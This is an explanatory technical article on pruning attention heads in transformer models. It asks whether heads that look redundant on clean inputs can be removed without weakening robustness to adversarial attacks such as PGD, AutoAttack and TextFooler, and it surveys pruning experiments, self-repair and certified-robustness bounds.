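# Attention heads and adversarial robustness: can redundant heads be pruned safely?

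## Attention heads, pruning and adversarial attacks

An attention head is one of several small units that run in parallel inside each attention layer of a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models and many image classifiers. Experiments since 2019 have shown that researchers can remove a large share of the heads from a trained model with little loss of accuracy on ordinary test inputs. Removing heads permanently, called pruning, makes the model smaller and reduces the computation needed to run it. But accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't measure how a model handles inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make it fail, so a head with no measurable effect on ordinary accuracy may still help or harm the model under attack.

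### What a head computes

A transformer holds one vector for each position in its input. A position is a word or word fragment in text, or a patch of an image. Attention layers move information between positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and its central formula has changed little since.

Each head multiplies every position's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that position. It takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys of all positions, divides the results by the square root of the key length $d_k$, and applies the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head's output at that position is the average of all the values under those weights. In matrix form, for head $i$ out of $H$:

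$$\mathrm{head}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(QW_i^Q)(KW_i^K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)VW_i^V$$

$$\mathrm{MultiHead}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{Concat}(\mathrm{head}_1,\dots,\mathrm{head}_H)\,W^O$$

In self-attention, the most common kind of attention, $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are all the same matrix of position vectors. The second line places the head outputs side by side and multiplies the result by another learned matrix, the output projection $W^O$. Vaswani and colleagues used vectors of length 512 and eight heads, so each head worked with vectors of length 64.

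The concatenation hides something simple, which is that the heads add up. Cut $W^O$ into $H$ horizontal blocks, one per head (in the original model, eight blocks of 64 by 512), and the layer's output becomes the sum of each head's output times its own block. The two forms are algebraically identical; *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) contains the derivation. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used the sum to give every head a switch:

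$$\mathrm{MHAtt}(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x), \qquad \xi_h \in \{0,1\}$$

Here $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is head $h$'s contribution after its block of the output projection. The model is unchanged when every $\xi_h$ is 1. Ablation temporarily sets one $\xi_h$ to 0 to measure what the head contributes. Head pruning sets it to 0 permanently and deletes the head's weights. For example, the procedure in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) removes the head's slices from $W^Q$, $W^K$, $W^V$ and $W^O$ and rebuilds the layer from the remaining weights.

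The term "pruning" is used loosely. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025), a study of language models, uses it to mean only zeroing a head's output before the concatenation, not rebuilding the model without the head. Without retraining, this difference doesn't affect robustness, because both models compute the same function and the same attacks work on both. They differ only in memory and speed.

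Residual connections also help explain why a model can still work after losing heads. Each layer adds its attention output to its own input, so a position's vector passes through even when every switch in the layer is set to 0. The model loses whatever the missing heads would have brought in from other positions.

BERT-base, a 2018 language model used in many of these experiments, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total. The large translation model that Michel and colleagues also studied has 288, according to *Are sixteen heads really better than one?* (Michel, 2020), a blog account of the same work. Since each head can be kept or removed, BERT-base has about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible combinations, too many to try. Researchers therefore rank heads by an importance score, which estimates how much the model's loss (its numerical measure of error) would change if a given head were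 removed.

Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero and usually leaves every attention head running with fewer nonzero weights, whereas head pruning removes an entire head, and with it one route for passing information between positions. *S2AP* (2025), a method for pruning weights while preserving robustness, applies to all linear layers of a transformer except the "classification head", which is the model's final output layer rather than an attention head. Results on weight pruning may suggest what to expect from head pruning, but they can't replace testing it directly.

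### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that the model gets it wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Given a model with parameters $\theta$, an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and a set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted changes, find the change that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible:

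$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

For images, $\mathcal{S}$ is usually a box, meaning that no pixel value may change by more than some small $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file.

The threat model defines what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, which show how the loss responds to each input value, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs the model still gets right after each is attacked under the threat model, and it means little without the name of the attack.

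Four attacks recur in the literature on pruning and robustness.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). FGSM computes the gradient once and moves every input value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss: $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. They reasoned that networks behave almost linearly, and that in a linear sum over $n$ input values with average weight size $m$, tiny coordinated changes add up to a shift of $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n$. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), FGSM was designed for speed rather than to find the best possible perturbation, and many small steps work better than one large one.

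Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that alters an input in many small steps. If a step takes the input outside the permitted set, PGD moves it back inside. Careful experimenters repeat the run from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for defence, in adversarial training, where engineers attack the current model throughout training and train it on the resulting examples.

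*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) presents AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest input change that changes the model's prediction, and one searches at random without gradients, using only the model's output scores. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 defended models by 2022, scores its entries with AutoAttack.

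Attacks on text need other methods, because a word cannot be shifted by 8/255 as a pixel value can. TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), is a black-box attack on text classifiers. It repeatedly queries the model to rank the words of a sentence by their importance to the model's answer, then replaces the important ones with near-synonyms until the answer changes.

### Why the strength of the attack matters

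Computing the true maximum in the formula above is generally infeasible for a network of realistic size. An adversarial example may exist even when an attack fails to find one, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound.

Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models with an ensemble of attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. One CIFAR-10 classifier scored 89.48% under a gradient attack that used the standard cross-entropy loss and 0.00% under the full ensemble. The drop was much smaller for adversarially trained models, such as the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, which fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

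Croce and Hein identified one way a gradient attack can make a model look more robust than it is. When a classifier puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. When they divided such a model's raw output scores by a constant, its predictions stayed the same but PGD began to work again. Removing heads can also change the scale of a model's outputs, so a pruned model that does better than the original under one gradient attack may only have become harder to attack by that method. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

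Attacks on text give less reliable estimates of robust accuracy, which can be too high or too low without human checking. Accuracy under TextFooler can be too high because stronger attacks exist. The attack in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) cut accuracy by a further 15% on average over the models and datasets in its tests. Estimates can also be too low because many text attacks counted as successful are invalid. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to standard language tasks and had people check the results. Around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning of the original or misled the human annotators as well. If a swapped word turns a positive review into a lukewarm one, a classifier that changes its answer has not made a mistake, and counting it as one understates robust accuracy.

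A challenge set is a fixed test set designed to defeat shortcuts. For instance, it may contain sentence pairs that a model can label correctly only if it handles negation or compares numbers. Every model gets the same questions, and the labels are usually correct. The set measures how well a model copes with a known kind of difficulty. An attack instead searches for inputs on which one particular model fails, and the search must be repeated after any change to the model. A model may do well on the challenge set and still perform very badly under attack.

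The benchmark that Wang and colleagues built from their filtered examples falls in between. Its machine-made items were generated as attacks on BERT and RoBERTa models, and the team kept only those that fooled all of these models. They can also fool other models. ELECTRA-Large, which was not used to generate them, averaged 93.16 on the ordinary tasks but 41.69 on the benchmark. Yet a fixed set of examples cannot replace an attack on the model being tested. Mądry and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks computed on the network itself, and more than 64% against black-box attacks transferred from other networks. An experimenter who generates adversarial examples once, on the full model, and then reuses them on the pruned one is therefore giving the pruned model an easier test.

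### Four reasons why a head can look redundant

Michel and colleagues called a head "redundant given the rest of the model" if the model performed about as well with that head masked. They cautioned that their first results were valid only on specific and rather small test sets. A head is therefore redundant only relative to a particular model and test set. At least four different situations can lead to a head being labeled redundant.

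If two heads in a layer write nearly the same vector, removing one halves their joint contribution but keeps its direction, which may be enough for later layers. Both heads will then seem expendable in tests that remove one head at a time, even if removing both would badly damage the model.

It may do nothing. Its output may be close to zero, or may lie in a direction that no later layer uses.

When a head is removed, other heads may compensate for it. The removal changes the input to later layers, and a later head that previously contributed little can contribute more on the new input. This happens within a single forward pass, without retraining. An ablation then measures the removed head's contribution minus the compensation, so the measured effect can be near zero even for a head that normally contributes a lot.

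Or the head may matter only on inputs that are missing from the test set. For example, removing a head that resolved double negatives would not change the score on a test set that contains none.

Clean accuracy looks the same in all four cases. Telling them apart takes further experiments: removing heads in pairs to expose duplicates, measuring the size of a head's output to find the idle ones, recording what the other heads do after a removal, and testing on different inputs. For robustness the distinction matters, and the formula with switches shows why. When an attacker changes a layer's input from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the layer's output moves by

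$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h\,\bigl[\mathrm{Att}_h(x+\delta) - \mathrm{Att}_h(x)\bigr]$$

A test on ordinary inputs measures the effect of removing $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$, but it reveals very little about the difference in the brackets, which is what the attacker uses. Deleting the head helps if that difference pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and hurts if it partly cancels the push from other heads.

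Pruning threatens robustness most directly when it removes a head that matters only on inputs missing from the test set, because attackers search for unusual inputs and the head was useful on some of them. Duplicates and stand-ins bear on robustness less directly. If an attack disturbs one head, another may still carry the information, and a pruned model has fewer such backups. However, two heads that compute the same thing from the same input are likely to fail on the same perturbation, in which case the duplicate gives no protection. Removing idle heads is harmless as long as they would stay idle on attacked inputs too.

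Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example of two heads that look equally dispensable on clean inputs but differ under attack. They trained a transformer with two layers, two heads and 1,218 parameters to perfect accuracy on a task that requires finding a repeated token. Removing either head did not reduce clean accuracy. A common rule of thumb is to prune the head with the smaller gradient, which would remove Head 0, whose gradient was about 50,000 times smaller than Head 1's. However, Head 0 was the head whose attention followed the content of the input. Pruning Head 1 left accuracy under PGD at 100% for all three perturbation sizes tested, while pruning Head 0 reduced it to 90% at the two larger sizes.

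Over 20 training runs, Zhang and colleagues found a mean accuracy under attack of 84.5% when they chose the head to prune by analysing its attention over the whole range of permitted perturbations, and 78.5% when they chose by gradient. The two rules picked different heads in only eight of the runs. The per-run scores move in steps of ten points, which is consistent with about ten test inputs per run, so a ten-point gap may reflect a single input. Zhang and colleagues present the experiment as a minimal proof of concept and leave open whether the effect holds in full-sized models. It does show that pruned models with equal clean accuracy can differ in robustness.

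### The question in exact form

"Can redundant heads be pruned safely?" has no answer until someone specifies which heads, removed how, with what retraining, and against which attacker.

The choice of heads includes how many to remove and how to pick them. Removing ten heads out of 144 is a different intervention from removing a hundred, and a ranking computed on clean data may differ from one computed on attacked data. A comparison with randomly chosen heads shows whether the ranking matters. The manner of removal includes whether the heads are removed all at once or in stages, and whether other components are removed too, since many compression methods also remove individual weights or whole layers.

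A model that goes through adversarial training after pruning may end up more robust than the original because of the extra training rather than the missing heads. *S2AP* separates the two effects for weight pruning by reporting robust accuracy both before and after fine-tuning, and experiments on head pruning need to do the same. A fair comparison also gives the unpruned model the same extra training.

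Finally, the attacker has to create new attacks for each model, using the same threat model and effort. The evaluation should report clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy, because any unaltered input that the pruned model gets wrong also counts against its robust accuracy. If both drop by two points, the pruned model has become slightly worse in general. A ten-point drop in robust accuracy while clean accuracy holds steady means the heads were redundant only on ordinary inputs.

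## Pruning experiments scored on ordinary inputs

The number of heads a transformer needs depends mostly on whether the experimenter retrains it after removing some. Published experiments without retraining removed roughly 20% to 60% of the heads, depending on the model and the task, before the score fell noticeably. With retraining, the share reached about 60% of all heads in one translation model and nearly 80% of the heads in the encoder of another, the part that reads the source sentence.

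### Removing one head, or all but one

Michel and colleagues first switched off heads in two trained models without changing anything else. One was a large English-to-French translation model with 96 heads in each of three kinds of attention: encoder self-attention over the source sentence, decoder self-attention over the translation written so far, and encoder-decoder attention, through which the decoder uses the source sentence. The other was BERT-base, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

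The usual score for translation is BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. Michel and colleagues masked each of the 96 encoder heads, one at a time. Only eight removals made a statistically significant difference to BLEU, and four of those raised it. The most damaging removal lowered BLEU by 0.53 points.

They then cut one layer at a time down to its single best head. In BERT this made no significant difference in any layer, and the largest drop was 0.96 percentage points. Most layers of the translation model could also be cut to one head without much loss, but cutting the last encoder-decoder layer lowered the model's score by 13.56 BLEU, more than a third.

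A conference reviewer objected that Michel and colleagues' result on reducing layers to one head was "an oracle result", because they had used the test set to pick each layer's best head, and that they had reduced only one layer at a time. Michel and colleagues answered the first objection by choosing the heads on separate data. BERT still showed no significant change in any layer, but now only half of the translation model's layers could be reduced to one head without a significant change, and the loss in its last encoder-decoder layer grew to 18.89 BLEU. The reviewer called the new results "very comforting", but the second objection still holds, because twelve layers that can each lose eleven heads separately may not be able to lose them all together. When Michel and colleagues pruned heads across the whole model, neither BERT nor the translation model could get down to one head per layer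 without retraining or a large loss.

They also checked whether the same heads matter on other data, using text from different genres for BERT and a collection of noisy text for the translation model. In both cases, the effect of removing a head on the first test set correlated with its effect on the second at above 0.5. On the noisy text, though, the effects were spread much more widely than on news. A head's importance therefore depends on the inputs even when nobody has altered them to fool the model.

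### The gradient score

Michel and colleagues ranked heads by how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to each head's switch $\xi_h$, averaged over inputs $x$ from the data:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^\top\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

To see where this comes from, treat the switch as a dial that can take any value between 0 and 1. A Taylor expansion around the intact model, where $\xi_h = 1$, gives the change in loss when the dial goes to 0:

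$$\mathcal{L}(x;\,\xi_h=0) - \mathcal{L}(x;\,\xi_h=1) \approx -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}$$

The head enters the layer's output as $\xi_h\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$, so by the chain rule the derivative is the dot product of the head's output with the gradient of the loss at that output. The absolute value comes before the averaging because a head may help on some inputs and hurt on others, and these effects would otherwise cancel. One forward and one backward pass over the data give the scores for all heads, whereas ablation needs a separate evaluation for each head. The last step divides each score by the $\ell_2$ norm of its layer's scores.

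The estimate is only first-order, so it can be inaccurate for a change as large as turning a head off completely. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) showed in *Entropy Meets Importance* that the added loss is at most the sum of the removed heads' scores plus an error term that grows with the squared size of those heads' outputs. Removing a head with a large output and a small gradient can therefore raise the loss by more than its score. Each score is also an estimate for removing that head while all the others stay in place.

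In an invented example, a layer has three heads, A, B and C, which score 0.40, 0.25 and 0.02 on clean inputs. Dividing by the norm of the three scores, 0.47, gives normalised scores of 0.85, 0.53 and 0.04, so C is pruned first. Normalisation can change the order across layers. If another layer's heads score 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, their normalised scores are 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33, so C is pruned before any of them, even though the 0.01 head has the lowest raw score. C's score is also an average, so the ranking does not distinguish a derivative of 0.02 on every input from a derivative of 1.00 on one input in fifty and zero on the rest.

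Michel and colleagues removed heads in steps of 10% in order of this score. Performance did not drop noticeably with 20% of the translation model's heads removed, or 40% of BERT's, but fell sharply beyond that. On other tasks, more of BERT's heads could be removed, about 50% for judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two sentences are paraphrases, and up to 60% for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Removing half of BERT's heads made it up to 17.5% faster on large batches of inputs, but barely faster on single inputs.

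The gradient score gave a better pruning order than the measured effect of removing each head alone, which puzzled another reviewer. One likely reason is that most single removals changed BLEU by less than the test could reliably detect, so a ranking based on those changes is partly chance.

The share of heads that can be pruned differs greatly between kinds of attention. When Michel and colleagues pruned each kind separately, the translation model reached a BLEU score of around 30 with only 20% of the heads left in either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention. Removing more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads ruined the model's performance. The decoder can access the source sentence only through encoder-decoder attention, and its residual connections can't replace that attention because they carry only the decoder's own vectors.

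Redundancy also takes time to develop. In a smaller German-to-English model, pruning after the first or second pass through the training data lowered BLEU roughly in proportion to the number of heads removed, regardless of their importance scores. From the tenth pass on, Michel and colleagues could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the original BLEU.

### Pruning with retraining

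Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let training itself decide which heads to drop. They multiplied each head's output by a learned gate $g_i$ and continued training a finished translation model with an added penalty on open gates. A direct count of open gates has no useful gradient, so they made each gate a random variable that can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between, and penalised the probability that it isn't 0:

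$$L(\theta,\phi) = L_{\mathrm{xent}}(\theta,\phi) + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{h}\bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0 \mid \phi_i)\bigr)$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{xent}}$ is the ordinary translation loss, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\phi_i$ sets the distribution of gate $i$. A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. Nearly every gate ended up almost fully open or almost fully closed, so the final model is a standard transformer with fewer heads.

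The encoder in these experiments had 48 heads, in six layers of eight. On English-to-Russian translation of the WMT data, a standard collection for translation research, Voita and colleagues pruned 38 heads and lost 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, they kept four heads and lost 0.25 BLEU. They froze the decoder during pruning so that it couldn't compensate for the pruned heads, but the rest of the encoder kept training. The result is therefore hard to compare with that of Michel and colleagues, who removed 20% of the heads from a translation model without further training.

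Voita and colleagues also asked what the surviving heads do. They called a head positional if it gave its largest attention weight to the same relative position at least 90% of the time, which in practice meant the previous or next token. They called it syntactic if it linked words in a grammatical relation, such as verb and object, at least 10% more accurately than a guess based on the usual distance between such words. The best head for finding a verb's object in the WMT data was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the guess. The third kind attends to rare words. Every model they trained had one in its first layer, and in the subtitle model it pointed to one of the two least frequent tokens in 83% of sentences containing an uncommon word.

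Pruning removed heads with these roles last. A subtitle model with 17 encoder heads left still had all the roles. With fewer heads, some roles moved to other heads, so that positional heads began to track grammar as well. A head that survives pruning and retraining may therefore do more than it did in the original model.

Voita and colleagues then pruned all three kinds of attention together. With 58 of 144 heads left, BLEU on WMT fell from 29.6 to 29.36, and with 26 left it fell to 28.90. A model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads reached 28.41. The extra heads seem to help the model learn, even when they can be removed afterward.

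Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, tested whether the choice of heads to prune matters, as it should if specialised heads are the most important. They removed heads at random and then fine-tuned what was left. Removing 60% of a translation model's 144 heads lowered BLEU by at most 0.15 on either of two language pairs. Leaving only one head in each layer lowered it by 1.62 and 1.03. Removing half of BERT's heads lowered its average score on four language tasks by less than one percentage point, but removing 90% lowered it by about seven points.

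Budhraja and colleagues also compared pruning plans that kept the supposedly important heads with plans that removed them. On English-to-Russian translation, the plan that kept them did better at three of five pruning levels and worse at two, and the two plans never differed by more than 0.40 BLEU. They chose the "important" heads using the layers and kinds of attention that Voita and colleagues had found to matter, such as the lower layers of self-attention. They did not identify and remove the positional or syntactic heads in their own models. Their result shows that location is a poor guide to pruning once the model is retrained, but it is little evidence against the finding about specialised heads. Location did matter in one respect, since removing all the heads from BERT's middle layers was worse than removing them from the same number of top and bottom layers in 14 of 16 comparisons.

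Fine-tuning explains much of this tolerance. Choi and colleagues also pruned heads at random, and BERT's MultiNLI accuracy fell to 67.32% with half of them removed. Budhraja and colleagues removed the same share and got 83.02% after ten passes of fine-tuning, close to the 83.69% of their intact model. The remaining heads changed by similar amounts throughout the network during fine-tuning, with no sign that a few of them compensated for those removed.

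There is also no single correct set of heads to keep. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) pruned both heads and the feed-forward layers between them, looking for parts of BERT that keep 90% of its performance. These "good" subnetworks varied with the random starting values used in fine-tuning, and in many cases even the "bad" ones performed strongly after being reset to BERT's original weights and fine-tuned separately. An article in The Gradient about the same work, under the same title, reports that whether about 70% of the heads survived was close to a coin toss between runs, because most heads had similarly low importance scores. Two engineers who follow the same procedure can therefore end up with equally accurate models that keep different heads and perhaps differ in robustness.

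The number of heads that can be pruned also depends on the task. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Prunability of Attention Heads in Multilingual BERT* that a multilingual model lost about as much performance as ordinary BERT when pruned for four English tasks, but lost more on a test of transfer between languages. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers a simple explanation for why this number might vary. In its theoretical model, each input has one relevant token, marked by one of $F$ hidden features. With two modified forms of softmax, a model with $H$ heads could lose roughly $H - F$ of them, leaving about one head per feature. If real models behave similarly, a test set that lacks some of the features will make too many heads look redundant.

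### Self-repair

Self-repair is when later parts of a model make up for an ablated head. Researchers first noticed it in GPT-2, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Three "name mover" heads copy the name to the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) compares what each later head contributes before and after all three are ablated. After the ablation, some later heads, known as backup heads, attend more to the name and copy it themselves. Other heads normally push the name's score down, but now they attend to it less and so suppress it less.

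In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) saw similar compensation when they ablated whole attention layers during factual recall. The effect also appeared in models trained without dropout, so it does not require that training method, which teaches a network to work with parts missing by switching off random units.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a head's direct effect is the amount that its output adds to the logit of the correct token without passing through later components. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared two changes:

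$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If ablating a head reduces its direct effect from 0.5 to about zero, but the correct token's logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed this kind of repair. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the repair exceeded the loss, and the model did better without the head.

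Part of the repair, possibly 30%, comes from layer normalisation rather than from other heads. This step rescales each position's vector to a standard size. Removing a head tends to shrink the vector, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda looked at one head of a small model on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. When they set its output to zero, as pruning does, this amplification occurred on every one of those tokens. Another part of the repair comes from neurons in the feed-forward layers that usually erase some of a head's output and have less to erase once the head is removed.

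Self-repair can make an early ranking of heads outdated as pruning proceeds, because a head that looked idle may have taken over a removed head's function a few steps later. The repair is also so uneven across ordinary tokens that a good average is weak evidence that it would hold on an input an attacker has chosen.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The gradient score depends on a head's output but not directly on where the head attends, so a head that focuses on one decisive word and a head that spreads its attention over the whole sentence can score the same. In October 2025 Choi and colleagues added attention entropy, which is low when a head concentrates its weight on few tokens and high when it spreads it out. Their combined score is

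$$\mathrm{HIES}_h = \alpha\,\widehat{\mathrm{HIS}}_h + (1-\alpha)\bigl(1-\widehat{\mathrm{AE}}_h\bigr)$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{HIS}}_h$ is the gradient score and $\widehat{\mathrm{AE}}_h$ the entropy, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Heads with the lowest combined score go first, so a focused head gets some protection even when its gradient is small.

The intact BERT averaged 86.80 on eight language tasks. With half the heads removed, the average was 81.43 using the combined score, 79.50 using the gradient score alone and 69.82 using random choice. With 10% removed, the combined and gradient scores gave almost the same average, at 86.50 and 86.42. Choi and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ for each task and pruning level, which gives their method an advantage over the plain gradient score. The entropy term still seems to be informative, since removing half the heads, starting with the most focused,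 left an average of 66.44, worse than random pruning. On a large image classifier with a fifth of its heads removed, they report that the combined score gave 49.82% higher accuracy, in relative terms, than the gradient score alone.

*Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) addresses outdated rankings by removing one head at a time and recomputing all the scores on the smaller model after each removal. A head's score is the product of the sizes of the gradients for its query, key and value weights. The method computes these gradients from the size of the model's output rather than from its loss. Guo and Sheridan confirmed that removing a single head changes the gradients in other layers, which is why the scores are recomputed.

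| Model and task | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, financial sentiment | 117 of 144 | 96.82% | 90.08% |
| ALBERT, sentence inference | 3 of 12, shared by all layers | 84.48% | 77.76% |
| RoBERTa, tweet sentiment | 245 of 384 | 87.80% | 86.40% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, language identification | 105 of 144 | 99.73% | 90.97% |

The accuracies come from Guo and Sheridan. Each head count is the number of parameters the model lost divided by the number in one head, which is 196,800 in BERT. ALBERT uses the same weights in all 12 of its layers, so removing one head removes it from every layer.

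RoBERTa lost almost nothing, but the other three models lost between six and nine percentage points, so many of the heads removed from them were not redundant even on clean inputs. Guo and Sheridan compared their method with entropy, random removal and reversed orders, but not with the gradient score of Michel and colleagues. It remains unknown whether recomputing Guo and Sheridan's score works better than that simpler ranking.

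### Heads that share keys and values

In BERT every head has its own query, key and value projections. Most current language models instead use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head, as *HydraHead* (2026) describes. If $g(h)$ is the group that query head $h$ belongs to, the head computes

$$\mathrm{head}_h = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_h K_{g(h)}^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)V_{g(h)}$$

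Llama 3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads in each layer, according to *QK-Wanda* (2026), so four query heads share each key-value head. "Removing a head" can therefore mean two operations.

*Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) removes individual query heads and deletes a key-value head only once all of its query heads are gone. The switch formula still applies, with one switch per query head. The memory saving is smaller, however, because a language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens while generating text, and a group that has lost only some of its query heads must keep both, as *EfficientLLM* (2025) explains.

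Alternatively, the engineer can remove a key-value head along with every query head that uses it, as *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) does. In Llama 3.1-8B, this removes four query heads at a time. A redundant query head may share its group with three useful ones, so a whole group is less likely to be expendable than a single head. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) ranks query heads individually, but each head's score combines a value from its own weights with an equal share of its group's key-value score. It computes these scores from the weights alone, without running the model.

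Percentages from BERT therefore don't apply directly to newer models, and a claim that "40% of heads" are redundant is ambiguous unless the unit being counted is specified. Sharing may also affect robustness, because an attacker's change to the input that alters a shared key alters the attention of all four query heads in the group. Those heads are therefore less independent as backups than four separate heads would be.

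### No attacked inputs

None of these experiments included adversarial attacks. The gradient score is averaged over ordinary data, the gates are learned from the loss on ordinary sentences, and the final results are BLEU or accuracy on unaltered test sets. This can be easy to miss because Budhraja and colleagues use "robustness" to mean a model's tolerance of pruning, and Guo and Sheridan use it for a curve of clean accuracy against the share of heads removed.

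Choi and colleagues come closer, since they describe stability as a proxy for resilience to changed inputs. However, they measure it on ordinary benchmarks, against the unpruned model. Their largest gain, a factor of 2.04, was on the grammaticality task with half the heads removed, where stability rose from 40.84% to 83.13%. On the same task, removing the most focused heads first gave a stability of 81.21%, although the model's score dropped from 76.69 to 50.00. A pruned model can therefore have high stability and still perform poorly, and one that reproduced the original's answers would also reproduce its mistakes on adversarial examples.

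Clean-input experiments can identify candidate heads for removal, but deciding which are safe to remove requires different data, so some later methods compute the importance score on attacked inputs. The clean ranking can mislead, as in the small transformer described earlier, where the gradient rule picked the wrong one of two heads. In the invented example, head C would score 0.02 on clean inputs whether it stayed inactive under attack or determined the answer.

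## Theory and formal verification

Small counterexamples rule out any general theorem that redundant heads are safe to remove. Two heads may both look expendable on ordinary inputs, yet removing one makes the model harder to attack and removing the other makes it easier. Proofs are still useful because they can show that no input change within a stated size makes a model fail, which attacks cannot establish. A model with such a proof has certified robustness.

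### Margin divided by sensitivity

A classifier gives each class a score. Its margin on an input $x$, written $m(x)$, is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the answer is correct as long as the margin is positive. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If the margin has Lipschitz constant $L$, an attacker who changes the input by $\delta$ can lower the margin by at most $L\|\delta\|$:

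$$m(x+\delta) \;\ge\; m(x) - L\,\|\delta\|$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $\|\delta\|$ is smaller than $m(x)/L$. The safe radius $r(x)$, which is the distance from $x$ to the nearest adversarial example, is therefore at least the margin divided by the constant:

$$r(x) \;\ge\; \frac{m(x)}{L}$$

In an invented example, two heads add directly to the margin. Head A adds 2.0 and has Lipschitz constant 1. Head B adds 1.0 and has constant 3. The constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, which gives these guarantees:

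| Heads kept | Margin | Constant | Guaranteed safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3.0 | 4 | 0.75 |
| A only | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| B only | 1.0 | 3 | 0.33 |

The margin is positive in all three rows, so the predicted label and clean accuracy are the same in each. But removing B raises the guaranteed radius from 0.75 to 2.0, and removing A lowers it to 0.33.

More generally, suppose head $h$ adds $m_h$ to the margin and $L_h$ to the constant. A little algebra shows that removing it raises the guarantee exactly when

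$$\frac{m_h}{L_h} < \frac{m}{L}$$

Removing a head helps when it contributes less margin per unit of sensitivity than the model as a whole. Rankings computed on clean data, such as the gradient importance score, roughly estimate $m_h$ but contain no information about $L_h$. In the example, such a ranking would remove B first, which happens to be right. But if A's constant were 3 and B's were 0.2, the same ranking would still remove B, and the guarantee would fall from 0.94 to 0.67. Removing A instead would raise it to 5.0.

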